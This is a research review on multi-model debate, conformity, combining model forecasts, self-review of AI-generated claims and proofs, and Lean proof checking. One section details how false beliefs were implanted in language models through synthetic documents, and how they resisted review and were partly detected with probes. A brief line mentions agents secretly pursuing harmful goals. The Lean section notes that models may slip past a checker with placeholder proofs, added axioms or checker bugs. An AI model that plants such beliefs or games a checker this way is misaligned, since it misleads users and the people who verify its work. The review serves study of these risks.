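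*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) measured how often six small open models, answering with a single letter, gave up right answers when prompted again. A plain request to double-check made them give up 10.3% of their right answers. Six neutral reminders, such as one to review the question carefully, raised this to 19.7%. Six lines that stated a wrong answer without naming a source raised it to 66.5%, and attributing those lines to a panel of experts raised it to 79.4%.

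Hu and Qu conclude that most apparent conformity is a response to repeated text, whether or not the text is attributed to a speaker. Some of it may not be a response to the wrong answer, since a model that had just given the right answer still abandoned it 25.7% of the time when the six inserted lines repeated that same answer. Any inserted text seems to disrupt these models easily, so their rates may be a poor guide to larger models that reason before answering.

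Hao and colleagues' main result is also limited to one round of exchange among identical copies of an older model answering multiple-choice questions. In the same design, they also tracked individual answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus, and found that seeing peers' answers led to at least as many corrections as new mistakes. But the numbers were small, and only GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro made clearly more corrections than new mistakes. A mixed group of models could behave differently, because its members may not make the same mistakes.

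### What agreement is worth after a debate

Debate can also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Copies of a model that have read one another's answers may agree because one persuaded the rest. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test of Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions, debate was about as accurate as a vote with a similar number of tokens, but the copies ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers.

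Batra and colleagues found the same pattern in their three models. After three rounds, debate was about a point more accurate than the initial vote in two models, and its effect on accuracy in the third was unclear. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than when the copies reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds.

To measure the lost independence, they estimated how many independent voters the three copies were worth:

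effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the copies' chances of being right. The three copies count as three voters when *ρ* is 0, meaning their mistakes are unrelated, and as one voter when *ρ* is 1, meaning they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds on questions that had initially divided them, the debating copies counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, while copies that had reconsidered alone counted as 1.70 to 2.10.

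Models asked the same question again can move toward agreement even without seeing each other's answers. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven different model judges decide whether computer programs were correct. On the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict throughout, one round of debate raised unanimity from 39.5% to 95.2%, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. In a separate comparison on 280 programs, reconsidering without any peer information produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity. Batra and colleagues' models converged much less when they reconsidered alone, perhaps because they usually had more than two answers to choose from.

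A split vote before debate gave little warning that the majority was wrong, although Shu concludes that debate removes a useful warning. The majority was right on 91% of the initial split votes and 93% of the unanimous ones. Shu's evidence is that 16 of the majority's 24 initial errors came with a split vote, while all 22 errors after three rounds were unanimous. But about 60% of all the initial votes were split, so split votes were only slightly overrepresented among the errors.

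A close vote was a stronger warning of error in the full set of 600 programs, where the majority was right on 65% of four-to-three votes and 85% of the others. Most of those close cases dropped out of the debate because at least one judge's reply was unreadable. Shu's advice to run any outside check before the judges reconsider is still sensible. A developer who records the first votes can send the programs with the closest votes for checking, whatever the judges agree on later.

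## Discussion among different models

Copies of one model gain little from discussion, probably because they tend to make the same mistakes. Models from different companies may be able to catch one another's mistakes. In two studies that compared groups of different models with groups of copies, only the groups of different models clearly improved.

### Three small models in a chat room

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) adapted an experiment first run with people. They used three small, cheap models: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

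Each model first answered alone and wrote a short justification. Three models, one from each company, then joined a simulated chat room. They took turns in random order, writing messages of about seven words, until all three declared the same answer or ten rounds had passed. A model could see its own first answer but learned the others' views only from the chat. Finally, each model read the conversation and answered alone again.

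In the first task, the models looked at photographs of a glass jar and estimated how many small plastic disks it held. There were 14 photographs, each with a one-euro coin for scale, and the true numbers ranged from 38 to 589. Twelve groups discussed each photograph, and all but one of the 168 groups reached agreement.

The researchers measured error as the squared difference between the base-10 logarithms of the estimate and the true number, so an estimate that is half the true number counts as badly as one that is double. The last column below converts this error into a typical factor by which the estimates were wrong.

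| Estimate | Mean squared error | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| One model, before discussion | 0.230 | 3.0 |
| Average of the group's three first estimates | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Estimate agreed in discussion | 0.164 | 2.5 |
| One model, after discussion | 0.159 | 2.5 |

Before discussion, a model's typical estimate for a jar of 300 disks would be about 100 or 900. Averaging accounts for about half of the improvement from a single first estimate to an agreed one, and discussion for the rest.

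In another condition, the models saw one another's first estimates and revised their own without talking. This also reduced the error, but the estimates agreed on in the chat were more accurate (p = 0.0014), so the chat helped beyond letting the models see one another's estimates.

### Conference papers and football matches

The second task used 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference had accepted half for oral presentation and rejected the rest, and the researchers matched the two groups for length. The models rated each paper from 1 to 10, and the researchers scored the ratings against the conference's decisions.

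The agreed ratings had a lower (better) Brier score than the average of the same members' first ratings, and the models' individual ratings also improved. Both effects were small, about a quarter and a fifth of the standard deviation of the changes, respectively. On 82 of the papers, the models repeated the agreed rating when they answered alone again.

It isn't clear that the models became better at telling good papers from bad ones. If the first ratings were too generous, rating every paper more harshly could also have lowered the score. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues report no separate measure of discrimination.

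Discussion also made groups somewhat better at detecting when an AI agent was secretly pursuing a harmful goal.

The last task was to forecast the 2026 football World Cup. The researchers collected the forecasts for each round before it was played, so no model could have seen the results during training. They asked the models who would win each of the 12 groups and 32 knockout matches, and recorded the odds on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. To make the scores comparable, they scored the probability that each source gave to the market's favourite.

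They list all the forecasts, so the average Brier scores can be calculated:

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of 12 separate forecasts | 0.184 |
| Average of four agreed forecasts | 0.176 |
| Polymarket | 0.165 |
| 75% for every favourite | 0.165 |

The agreed forecasts were more accurate than the separate ones on 31 of the 44 events (p = 0.0016). They were statistically indistinguishable from the market's (p = 0.26), even though bettors knew about recent results and injuries. The models had no web access, and their training data ended at least ten months before the tournament.

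This result is less impressive than it sounds. With only 44 events, even the separate forecasts were not significantly worse than the market's (p = 0.067), and giving every favourite a 75% chance would have matched the market.

Much of the gain from discussion may also have come from greater confidence in favourites rather than better judgement about football. Favourites won 80% of the time, but the models gave them an average chance of 63% before discussion and 64% after it. Adding the same 1.1 points to every first forecast would have produced nearly half of the improvement. The question also changed, because a model working alone divided 100% among the teams, whereas a group named a winner and gave that team a probability. Naming a winner could itself make the models more confident in the favourite.

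### Which tests carry the weight

Some of the study's p-values are as small as 2 × 10⁻⁸³. They come from repeatedly drawing random subsets of the same answers, averaging each subset, and comparing the averages with and without discussion. Drawing more subsets makes the p-value smaller without adding any data. The test statistics for all four tasks are almost identical (19.1 to 19.4), although the effects differ in size. When the two sets of averages barely overlap, the statistic depends almost entirely on the number of subsets drawn.

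The paired comparisons are much better evidence, because they measure each group's agreed answer against the average of its members' first answers. They can still overstate the certainty. The 600 groups in the paper-review task rated only 100 papers, and groups rating the same paper probably made similar mistakes. The World Cup result of 31 events out of 44 avoids this problem by counting each event once.

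### Three copies gained nothing

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues repeated the disk-counting task with groups of three copies of the same model. Discussion did not produce significantly better estimates than averaging the copies' first answers for any of the three models tested. Discussion did improve the estimates of a sample of mixed groups of the same size.

This comparison partly makes up for the lack of a control in which the models were simply asked again. The copies also saw the photograph again and discussed it, so a second look can't explain the mixed groups' gain unless it helps only when the models differ.

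The evidence from paper review is weaker. On a subset of 20 papers, the mixed groups improved significantly (p = 0.023) and the copies did not, though Claude's copies came fairly close (p = 0.098). A significant result for only one kind of group doesn't prove that the two kinds differ, and the researchers report no direct test of the difference.

Mixed groups also differ from groups of copies because their members make different mistakes and vary in how good they are at the task. A mixed group could improve just by favouring its best member's answers, which a group of equally good copies can't do. If that is what happened, an average that gave the best model more weight might work as well as a discussion.

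### Why differing errors matter

Suppose a jar holds 300 disks. One model guesses 260 and another 360, so they are wrong by 40 and 60. Their average, 310, is wrong by only 10. If the first model had guessed 340 instead, it would still have been wrong by 40, but the average would have been 350, which is wrong by 50.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the general rule, which is an exact identity:

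squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

This is 2,600 − 2,500 = 100 for the first pair of guesses and 2,600 − 100 = 2,500 for the second. Disagreement therefore helps a group as long as it doesn't come from less accurate members.

Models that discuss their estimates can reach a more accurate answer than any average of those estimates. Suppose the 300 disks lie in 12 layers of 25. One model counts the 12 layers correctly but thinks each holds 10 disks, so it estimates 120. The other correctly counts 25 disks per layer but sees only 6 layers, so it estimates 150. Any average of their estimates lies between 120 and 150, but if each model accepts the part that the other got right, they reach 300. Two copies of the same model that had both missed half the layers could not correct each other this way. Discussion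 can also make the answer worse, since two models that combined the mistaken counts would reach 60.

People seem to gain from this kind of reasoning. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026), groups of four people discussed general-knowledge questions. Their agreed estimates had an average error of 0.72 on a normalised scale, compared with 1.18 for the average of their first guesses. Groups told to break the problem into parts also did better than groups told to combine their guesses. The AI study doesn't analyse what the three models wrote in their seven-word messages, so we don't know whether they did anything similar.

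Models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even across companies, so discussion may help the strongest models less than it helps weaker ones.

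In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions. By the formula for effective voters that Batra and colleagues applied to debate, three models with this correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. This probably understates their diversity, because some of the correlation reflects events that nobody could have predicted. For example, two models that both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will always have identical errors, although neither has made a mistake.

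Even modest differences between models can improve their combined forecast. Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models, using 113 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best combination used two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok ranked only third on its own, but leaving it out worsened the combined forecast the most because its forecasts were least like those of the other general-purpose models. The researchers chose the combination on the same questions they used to score it and give no confidence intervals, so the ranking is only suggestive. The models did not communicate with one another, and the whole benefit came from averaging their forecasts.

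### When the best member beats the group

A group of different models includes some that are worse than its best member. In three of Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' four tasks, the average of the best model's first answers was more accurate than the answers the mixed groups agreed on. The best model was Gemini for counting disks and forecasting football, and Claude for reviewing papers, where Gemini did worse than the groups.

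Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that discussion is useful because nobody can know in advance which model will be best. This argument is more convincing for forecasting than for estimating the number of disks in a jar. A developer could photograph a few jars, count the disks and quickly find that Gemini was far ahead. Forecasts take much longer to check, and Gemini's lead there was small. Picking the best of three models after seeing the results also slightly exaggerates its advantage.

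Groups fall short partly because models tend to compromise. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models rank items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon. Only one model in each team received the expert's explanations. The others often proposed a position halfway between its view and theirs. Teams that did this more had worse rankings (the correlation between compromising and the gap between team and expert was 0.55). Telling the team which model was the expert did not help on this task.

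Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different models on five sets of exam-style questions, and report that they fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. But "best member" here means whichever model happened to be right on each question, which a developer couldn't know without the answer key. Compared with the single model that was best overall, the teams lost much less:

| Percentage right | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | SimpleQA | HLE | MATH-500 |
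|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.5 | 78.0 | 52.0 | 29.0 | 73.5 |
| Team after discussion | 86.0 | 76.0 | 51.0 | 28.0 | 63.0 |

Each test had just 100 questions, so only the loss on MATH-500 is large enough to take seriously. Still, discussion didn't beat the best model on any of the five tests.

### Stronger models and a larger set of forecasts

Schneider and Schramm (2025) used larger models and many more forecasting questions in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the chances of 202 events from a Metaculus tournament, such as whether new claims for US unemployment benefits would exceed 220,000 in a given week. The outcomes were already known, so the test works only if the models' training data ended before the questions were published, which the researchers say it did.

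The models worked in groups of three. Each made a forecast, read the other two forecasts with their reasoning, and made a new one. The group's forecast was the median. Groups contained either three different models or three copies of the same model, and their members received either the same three pieces of background information or one piece each.

Schneider and Schramm scored the forecasts by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast scores 0.693.

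| Group | Information | Before | After | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Separate | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Copies | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Copies | Separate | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Different models improved by about 4% in both conditions, but only the gain with shared information was statistically significant. A log loss of 0.501 is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a 60.6% chance every time, and a log loss of 0.481 is equivalent to giving it a 61.8% chance.

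The evidence is weak because the researchers made four comparisons without correcting for the number of tests, and the usual correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. The contrast between different models and copies of the same model is a little more convincing. With shared information, their changes differ by 0.040, about two and a half times the standard error if the results are independent.

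Each question went to copies of only one model, in rotation. With shared information, almost all of the copies' increase in log loss came from Gemini, while the results for GPT-5 and Claude barely changed. This supports the claim that copies gain nothing from discussion, but not a general claim that discussion harms them.

In both studies, groups of different models improved after discussion, groups of copies did not, and the gains in forecasting were small. Discussion lowered the Brier score by 0.008 for the World Cup and by 0.009 for the Metaculus questions with shared information. Neither study asked different models to reconsider alone. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that Schneider and Schramm did not measure whether the models' errors differed.

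### Whether separate information helps copies

Schneider and Schramm expected groups to gain more when each member held different information. They couldn't test this properly because the background information didn't significantly improve the forecasts even before discussion, so the models had little to gain from sharing it.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini answered 375 Polymarket questions, each with up to 30 documents. All the copies received the most relevant half of the documents, and the researchers divided the rest among them. After the copies read one another's forecasts and reasoning, the Brier score fell from 0.206 to 0.178. When they exchanged only forecasts, it was 0.211.

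Copies can therefore gain from discussion when they have different information, but it is less clear that dividing the documents caused the gain. The score after discussion was 0.193 when every copy saw every document, which is worse than the 0.178 with divided documents. But the average over three runs with divided documents was 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the true difference could be close to zero.

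### Discussion compared with a vote

Taking a vote or an average of different models' answers can also improve reliability, without any discussion. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different small open models and compared three rounds of debate with a vote over nine separate answers from the same models. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, debate scored 88.4% and the vote scored 89.4%. Debate trailed by about the same margin on a second set of questions.

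Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. But collecting more separate answers from the same mix of models, without discussion, corrected at least as many errors. On knowledge questions, a vote among weaker models sometimes scored more than 10 points higher than the best model in the group. The benefit therefore came from combining different models rather than from discussion.

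Two other comparisons between mixed and same-model groups were also discouraging. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), debates among different models mostly scored between the worst and best same-model groups. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams of small models did worse than the better of the two corresponding same-model teams in six of eight cases.

These results may not conflict with the gains in counting disks. A minority's wrong answers don't change the result of a multiple-choice vote, but every wrong estimate affects an average, so discussion has more errors to correct when estimates are averaged. Extra samples also can't remove an error that all the models share. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that the average of 36 first estimates of the number of disks was less accurate than the average of 12 agreed estimates. For forecasts, neither deliberation study compared discussion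 with separate answers at the same cost, so a developer with several models should try averaging more of their separate forecasts before paying for discussion.

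## False claims that pass a model's own review

Developers often have a model generate many claims, such as answers or proofs, and then review them before a person sees any. The person's trust in the claims that pass should depend on how well the review separates true claims from false ones and on what share of the claims were true before the review.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 5% are true. A reviewer passes 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, so 45 of the 50 true claims and 95 of the 950 false ones pass. Only 45 of the 140 claims that pass, or 32%, are true.

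Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If *p* is the share of claims that are true at the start, *s* the share of true claims that pass and *k* the share of false claims that pass, then

share of passed claims that are true = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*k*]

Passing review multiplies the odds that a claim is true by *s*/*k*. In the example, this ratio is 9, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 9:19.

The table keeps *s* at 90% and shows the share of passed claims that are true.

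| False claims that pass | If 5% of claims are true at the start | If 50% are true at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 99% |
| 10% | 32% | 90% |
| 50% | 9% | 64% |
| 90% | 5% | 50% |

A reviewer that passes 10% of false claims looks reliable on questions the author gets right half the time. But on open research problems, where most attempts fail, two-thirds of the claims it passes may be false.

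### When the author and reviewer share an error

How often a reviewer accepts false claims depends on which false claims it sees. When a model reviews its own work, a gap in its knowledge that caused an error may also keep it from noticing that error. In Tu and colleagues' study, for example, about 23% of Qwen3-8B's factual answers were correct. When the model reviewed its answers with the reasoning in view, only 25% of those it accepted were correct.

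*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) proposes that shared errors explain the poor record of self-correction. The evidence includes an experiment by Tsui in which 14 models failed to correct an average of 64.5% of errors in their own outputs, although they could correct the same errors when someone else presented them.

Repeating the review doesn't help if the second review makes the same errors as the first. In this example, 5% of the claims are again true, and each of two reviewers passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones.

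| | True, of claims that pass once | True, of claims that pass three times |
|---|---|---|
| Every false claim has a 10% chance of passing each review | 32% | 97% |
| The same 10% of false claims pass every time | 32% | 28% |

With the second reviewer, the extra reviews remove only true claims. A developer can't tell from a single round of review which kind of reviewer they have.

Brilliant proves more generally that if a reviewer's verdict depends only on the claim and on a blind spot it shares with the author, then any number of reviews provides no more information about whether the claim is true than knowing the blind spot would. This result depends heavily on the assumption, which rules out a reviewer that notices anything else. Real reviewers probably fall somewhere between the two in the table.

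*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an error in a mathematics paper that survived human review and 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro before another AI system, OSVerify, found it. If each of the 12 rounds had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, all of them would miss it only once in 4,096 times. This single case was reported because the error was so hard to find, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

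Brilliant recommends having the same model review its work in a fresh session, without the reasoning that led to the claim. This could remove errors that arose during the conversation, but errors from training could remain because the fresh session has the same training.

### False beliefs implanted by training

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained false beliefs into models, then tested whether the models could find them. For each false claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. A language model used these paragraphs to generate documents such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts so that the model wouldn't bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

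They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, of four kinds:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025
- earlier events that could have happened but didn't, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
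- blatant errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square

The two comparison methods were to state the claim in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of 20 prompts, and to edit the model's weights directly.

The trained models repeated the claims and also used them in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven after learning that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). The false law of gravity even affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

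Slocum and colleagues then challenged the beliefs in three ways. They told the model that its recent training had included something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find what was wrong in a passage that supported the claim. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim over four turns, pointing out contradictions.

Most of the beliefs implanted with documents persisted. Telling the models to reason from first principles weakened these beliefs only slightly, and the models usually failed to find the false claim in the passage unless it was one of the least plausible. In the debates, the models often argued that Claude was mistaken, citing supporting details from the invented world.

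Review exposed the blatant errors more easily. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A request for criticism can therefore expose an error that a model makes in ordinary use. It may have done so here because the false law conflicted with so much else that the model had learned, while a false claim about Roman concrete conflicts with less.

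When the claim came only from the instructions, models often abandoned it under pressure. They had learned the correct information in training, so they could use it to check the claim. This fits the idea that a second look can catch errors from the conversation more easily than errors from training.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and found that none of four methods of increasing its thinking consistently weakened its belief in them. The methods included asking for up to 30 steps and forcing an exact number of tokens. The researchers also told the model to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and whether the claim contradicted other facts. In one trace, the model wrote that 350°F is the common advice for baking cakes, but chose 450°F. It rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning.

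The longest traces had only 1,200 tokens, because the model began to repeat itself beyond that, so the experiment provides little evidence about newer models that can reason usefully for much longer. But a more capable model won't necessarily be better at finding such errors. In another test by Slocum and colleagues, implanting beliefs worked better in larger models, and it worked even when the model had information about the technique.

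The scoring makes the beliefs look somewhat firmer than they were because the researchers left out ambiguous answers and refusals. A model that hedges gives its user some warning, and refusals made up about 20% of the trained model's answers to open questions about events after its original training. The untrained model already found many of the false claims about these events plausible, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events and implanted claims that they hadn't happened.

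The experiment is close to a worst case, because few false beliefs are supported by 40,000 consistent documents with almost nothing to contradict them. Ordinary training data often contains corrections alongside a mistake. The experiment still shows that a model can approve a false claim after every kind of self-examination the researchers tried. Another model without the same training could easily disagree, as Claude did, but a developer who waits for the two models to agree may lose the warning their disagreement gives.

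### Looking inside the model

Since the models' answers didn't expose most of the implanted beliefs, Slocum and colleagues looked for signs of them in the models' internal activity. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by the activity each statement produces. They trained the first probe on 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted claims.

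The probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except when the implanted claim was among the most blatantly false. It did the same when the claim came only from the instructions, even though models often gave those claims up under pressure. The probe's classifications were therefore a poor guide to whether a belief would survive scrutiny.

A stricter test worked better. The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 statements and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each statement. The probe identified most of the false claims but missed all the ones about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events.

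This probe had an advantage over a reviewer because the researchers could train it on dozens of implanted claims that they had already labelled true or false. It also may not have detected disbelief. Slocum and colleagues suspect that it relied partly on words expressing surprise, which were more common in the generated documents than in ordinary web text. A false belief that came from ordinary training might not leave this trace.

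### Proofs that passed a model's check

Mathematics can be used to test self-review on claims that nobody planted. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues used Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent built on Gemini, to attempt 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Thomas Bloom's public database listed them all as open. Aletheia wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical language and checked them itself, because the team didn't have enough experts to examine all 700.

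Mathematicians then graded the solutions that had passed:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that passed Aletheia's check | 212 |
| Solutions that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answered the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new, in whole or part | 5 |

Of the 200 gradable solutions, 137 (68.5%) had fundamental flaws, and only 6.5% correctly answered the question that Erdős had meant to ask.

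Feng and colleagues don't report how many correct solutions the check rejected, so we can't calculate exactly how often it passed correct or wrong answers. But if we count one final answer per problem, at most 625 answers were wrong, and 137 of those passed. The check therefore passed at least 22% of wrong answers, and passing multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by at most 4.6. That made the project manageable for a small team, but it was far too little for anyone to accept the results without reading them.

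Most of the 50 solutions that were correct but didn't answer the intended question failed because a term had more than one accepted meaning. Aletheia hadn't received the database's definitions and often chose a meaning that made the problem trivial. Other problems contained copying errors or omissions, some of them in Erdős's own papers.

One problem is whether, in any set of points in a plane with no four on a circle, at least one point must have almost as many different distances to the others as there are other points. Aletheia found a simple counterexample by placing all the points on two crossing lines. Elsewhere, Erdős had added the condition that no three points lie on a line, which rules out this counterexample. Aletheia also tried that version and got it wrong. Feng and colleagues count the counterexample among the 13, as a partial solution.

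In another case, Aletheia correctly solved a difficult problem about infinite networks, and the researchers confirmed that the database had copied the wording accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper, though he had stated it correctly in two others.

Some false claims passed human review too. The team once counted nine apparently new solutions, but cut the number to five after searching the literature and consulting more experts. Feng and colleagues found this search harder than checking the proofs. They also warn that a model may reproduce a published argument from its training data without attribution, and they say that none of the five solutions would merit a research paper on its own.

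### Checking a proof by computer

A proof checker reviews a proof with almost none of the author's blind spots. In Lean, the most widely discussed proof checker, the author writes the statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, so that one can reveal a bug in another.

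With a checker like this, the starting share of true claims hardly matters. Suppose, for illustration, that it passed one invalid proof in 10,000. More than 99.7% of the passed proofs in the opening example would then be valid, instead of 32%. The length of a proof hardly matters either. In November 2026, Lean's developers confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was found with Anthropic's Claude and runs to about 17 million lines, more than anyone could have read.

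Models can also use the checker while they search for a proof. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* reports an agent that solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems with Lean, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Mathematicians didn't have to sort through 137 flawed proofs to find the solutions. But someone first has to write each problem in Lean, and Feng and colleagues point out that only a tiny share of published mathematics is available in Lean for a model to build on.

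OpenAI's October 2026 release contained both kinds of proof. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

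OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. A reviewer who took the first paper's result as given might have found nothing wrong with the reasoning in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. It says an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

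Three withdrawals in a day are weak evidence of how many errors remain in the roughly 400 manuscripts without code. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious. Separately, OSVerify found mistakes in 11 papers. OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes, and human experts confirmed them.

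Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. That would help readers estimate how often its attempts succeed, which they need to know in order to judge an unchecked proof.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Lean checks that the code proves the statement written in it, but it can't check whether that statement matches the one in the paper or the original problem.

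A small mistake in translating a problem into code can change the problem. In 2022, OpenAI published computer-checked solutions to school and olympiad problems. One problem involved two functions, *f* and *g*, but the code gave the formula for *g* as a second formula for *f*, so the proof was valid but solved the wrong problem. Bailey (2022), in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, spotted the mistake, and one of OpenAI's researchers replied that it made the problem much easier.

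Sometimes the code covers only part of a paper. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Xena found about 38 (13%) whose code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader could wrongly assume that a paper with Lean code has had its main result checked. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from later in the paper.

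A model can also take shortcuts to get its code past the checker. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, and authors can add their own axioms. Readers need to rule out both, and Xena reports that nobody had yet tested OpenAI's code systematically. Lean has also had a bug that could let a false proof through. Such bugs are rare, but a model that searches hard for anything the checker will accept is more likely to find one than a person making an honest mistake.

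A written proof may be wrong even when the accompanying code proves the right theorem. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean code and found that the two proofs don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch therefore doesn't undermine the theorem, but checking the code doesn't show that the argument in the paper is correct.

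Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, so no program can translate all of it faithfully. This result covers all possible texts, but an expert can still compare one particular statement with its translation, which usually takes far less reading than checking the proof.

That comparison can require a lot of knowledge. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. The company described this as part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In a blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that the result establishes only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem excludes this form unless the proof also establishes further properties of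 the theory. Rerunning the checker can't resolve Woit's objection, because it concerns what the theorem means.

A developer might ask a model to compare the formal statement with the original problem, but a model that wrote the statement may misread the problem the same way again. Someone who knows the subject should therefore read the statement and its definitions before anyone relies on the proof.
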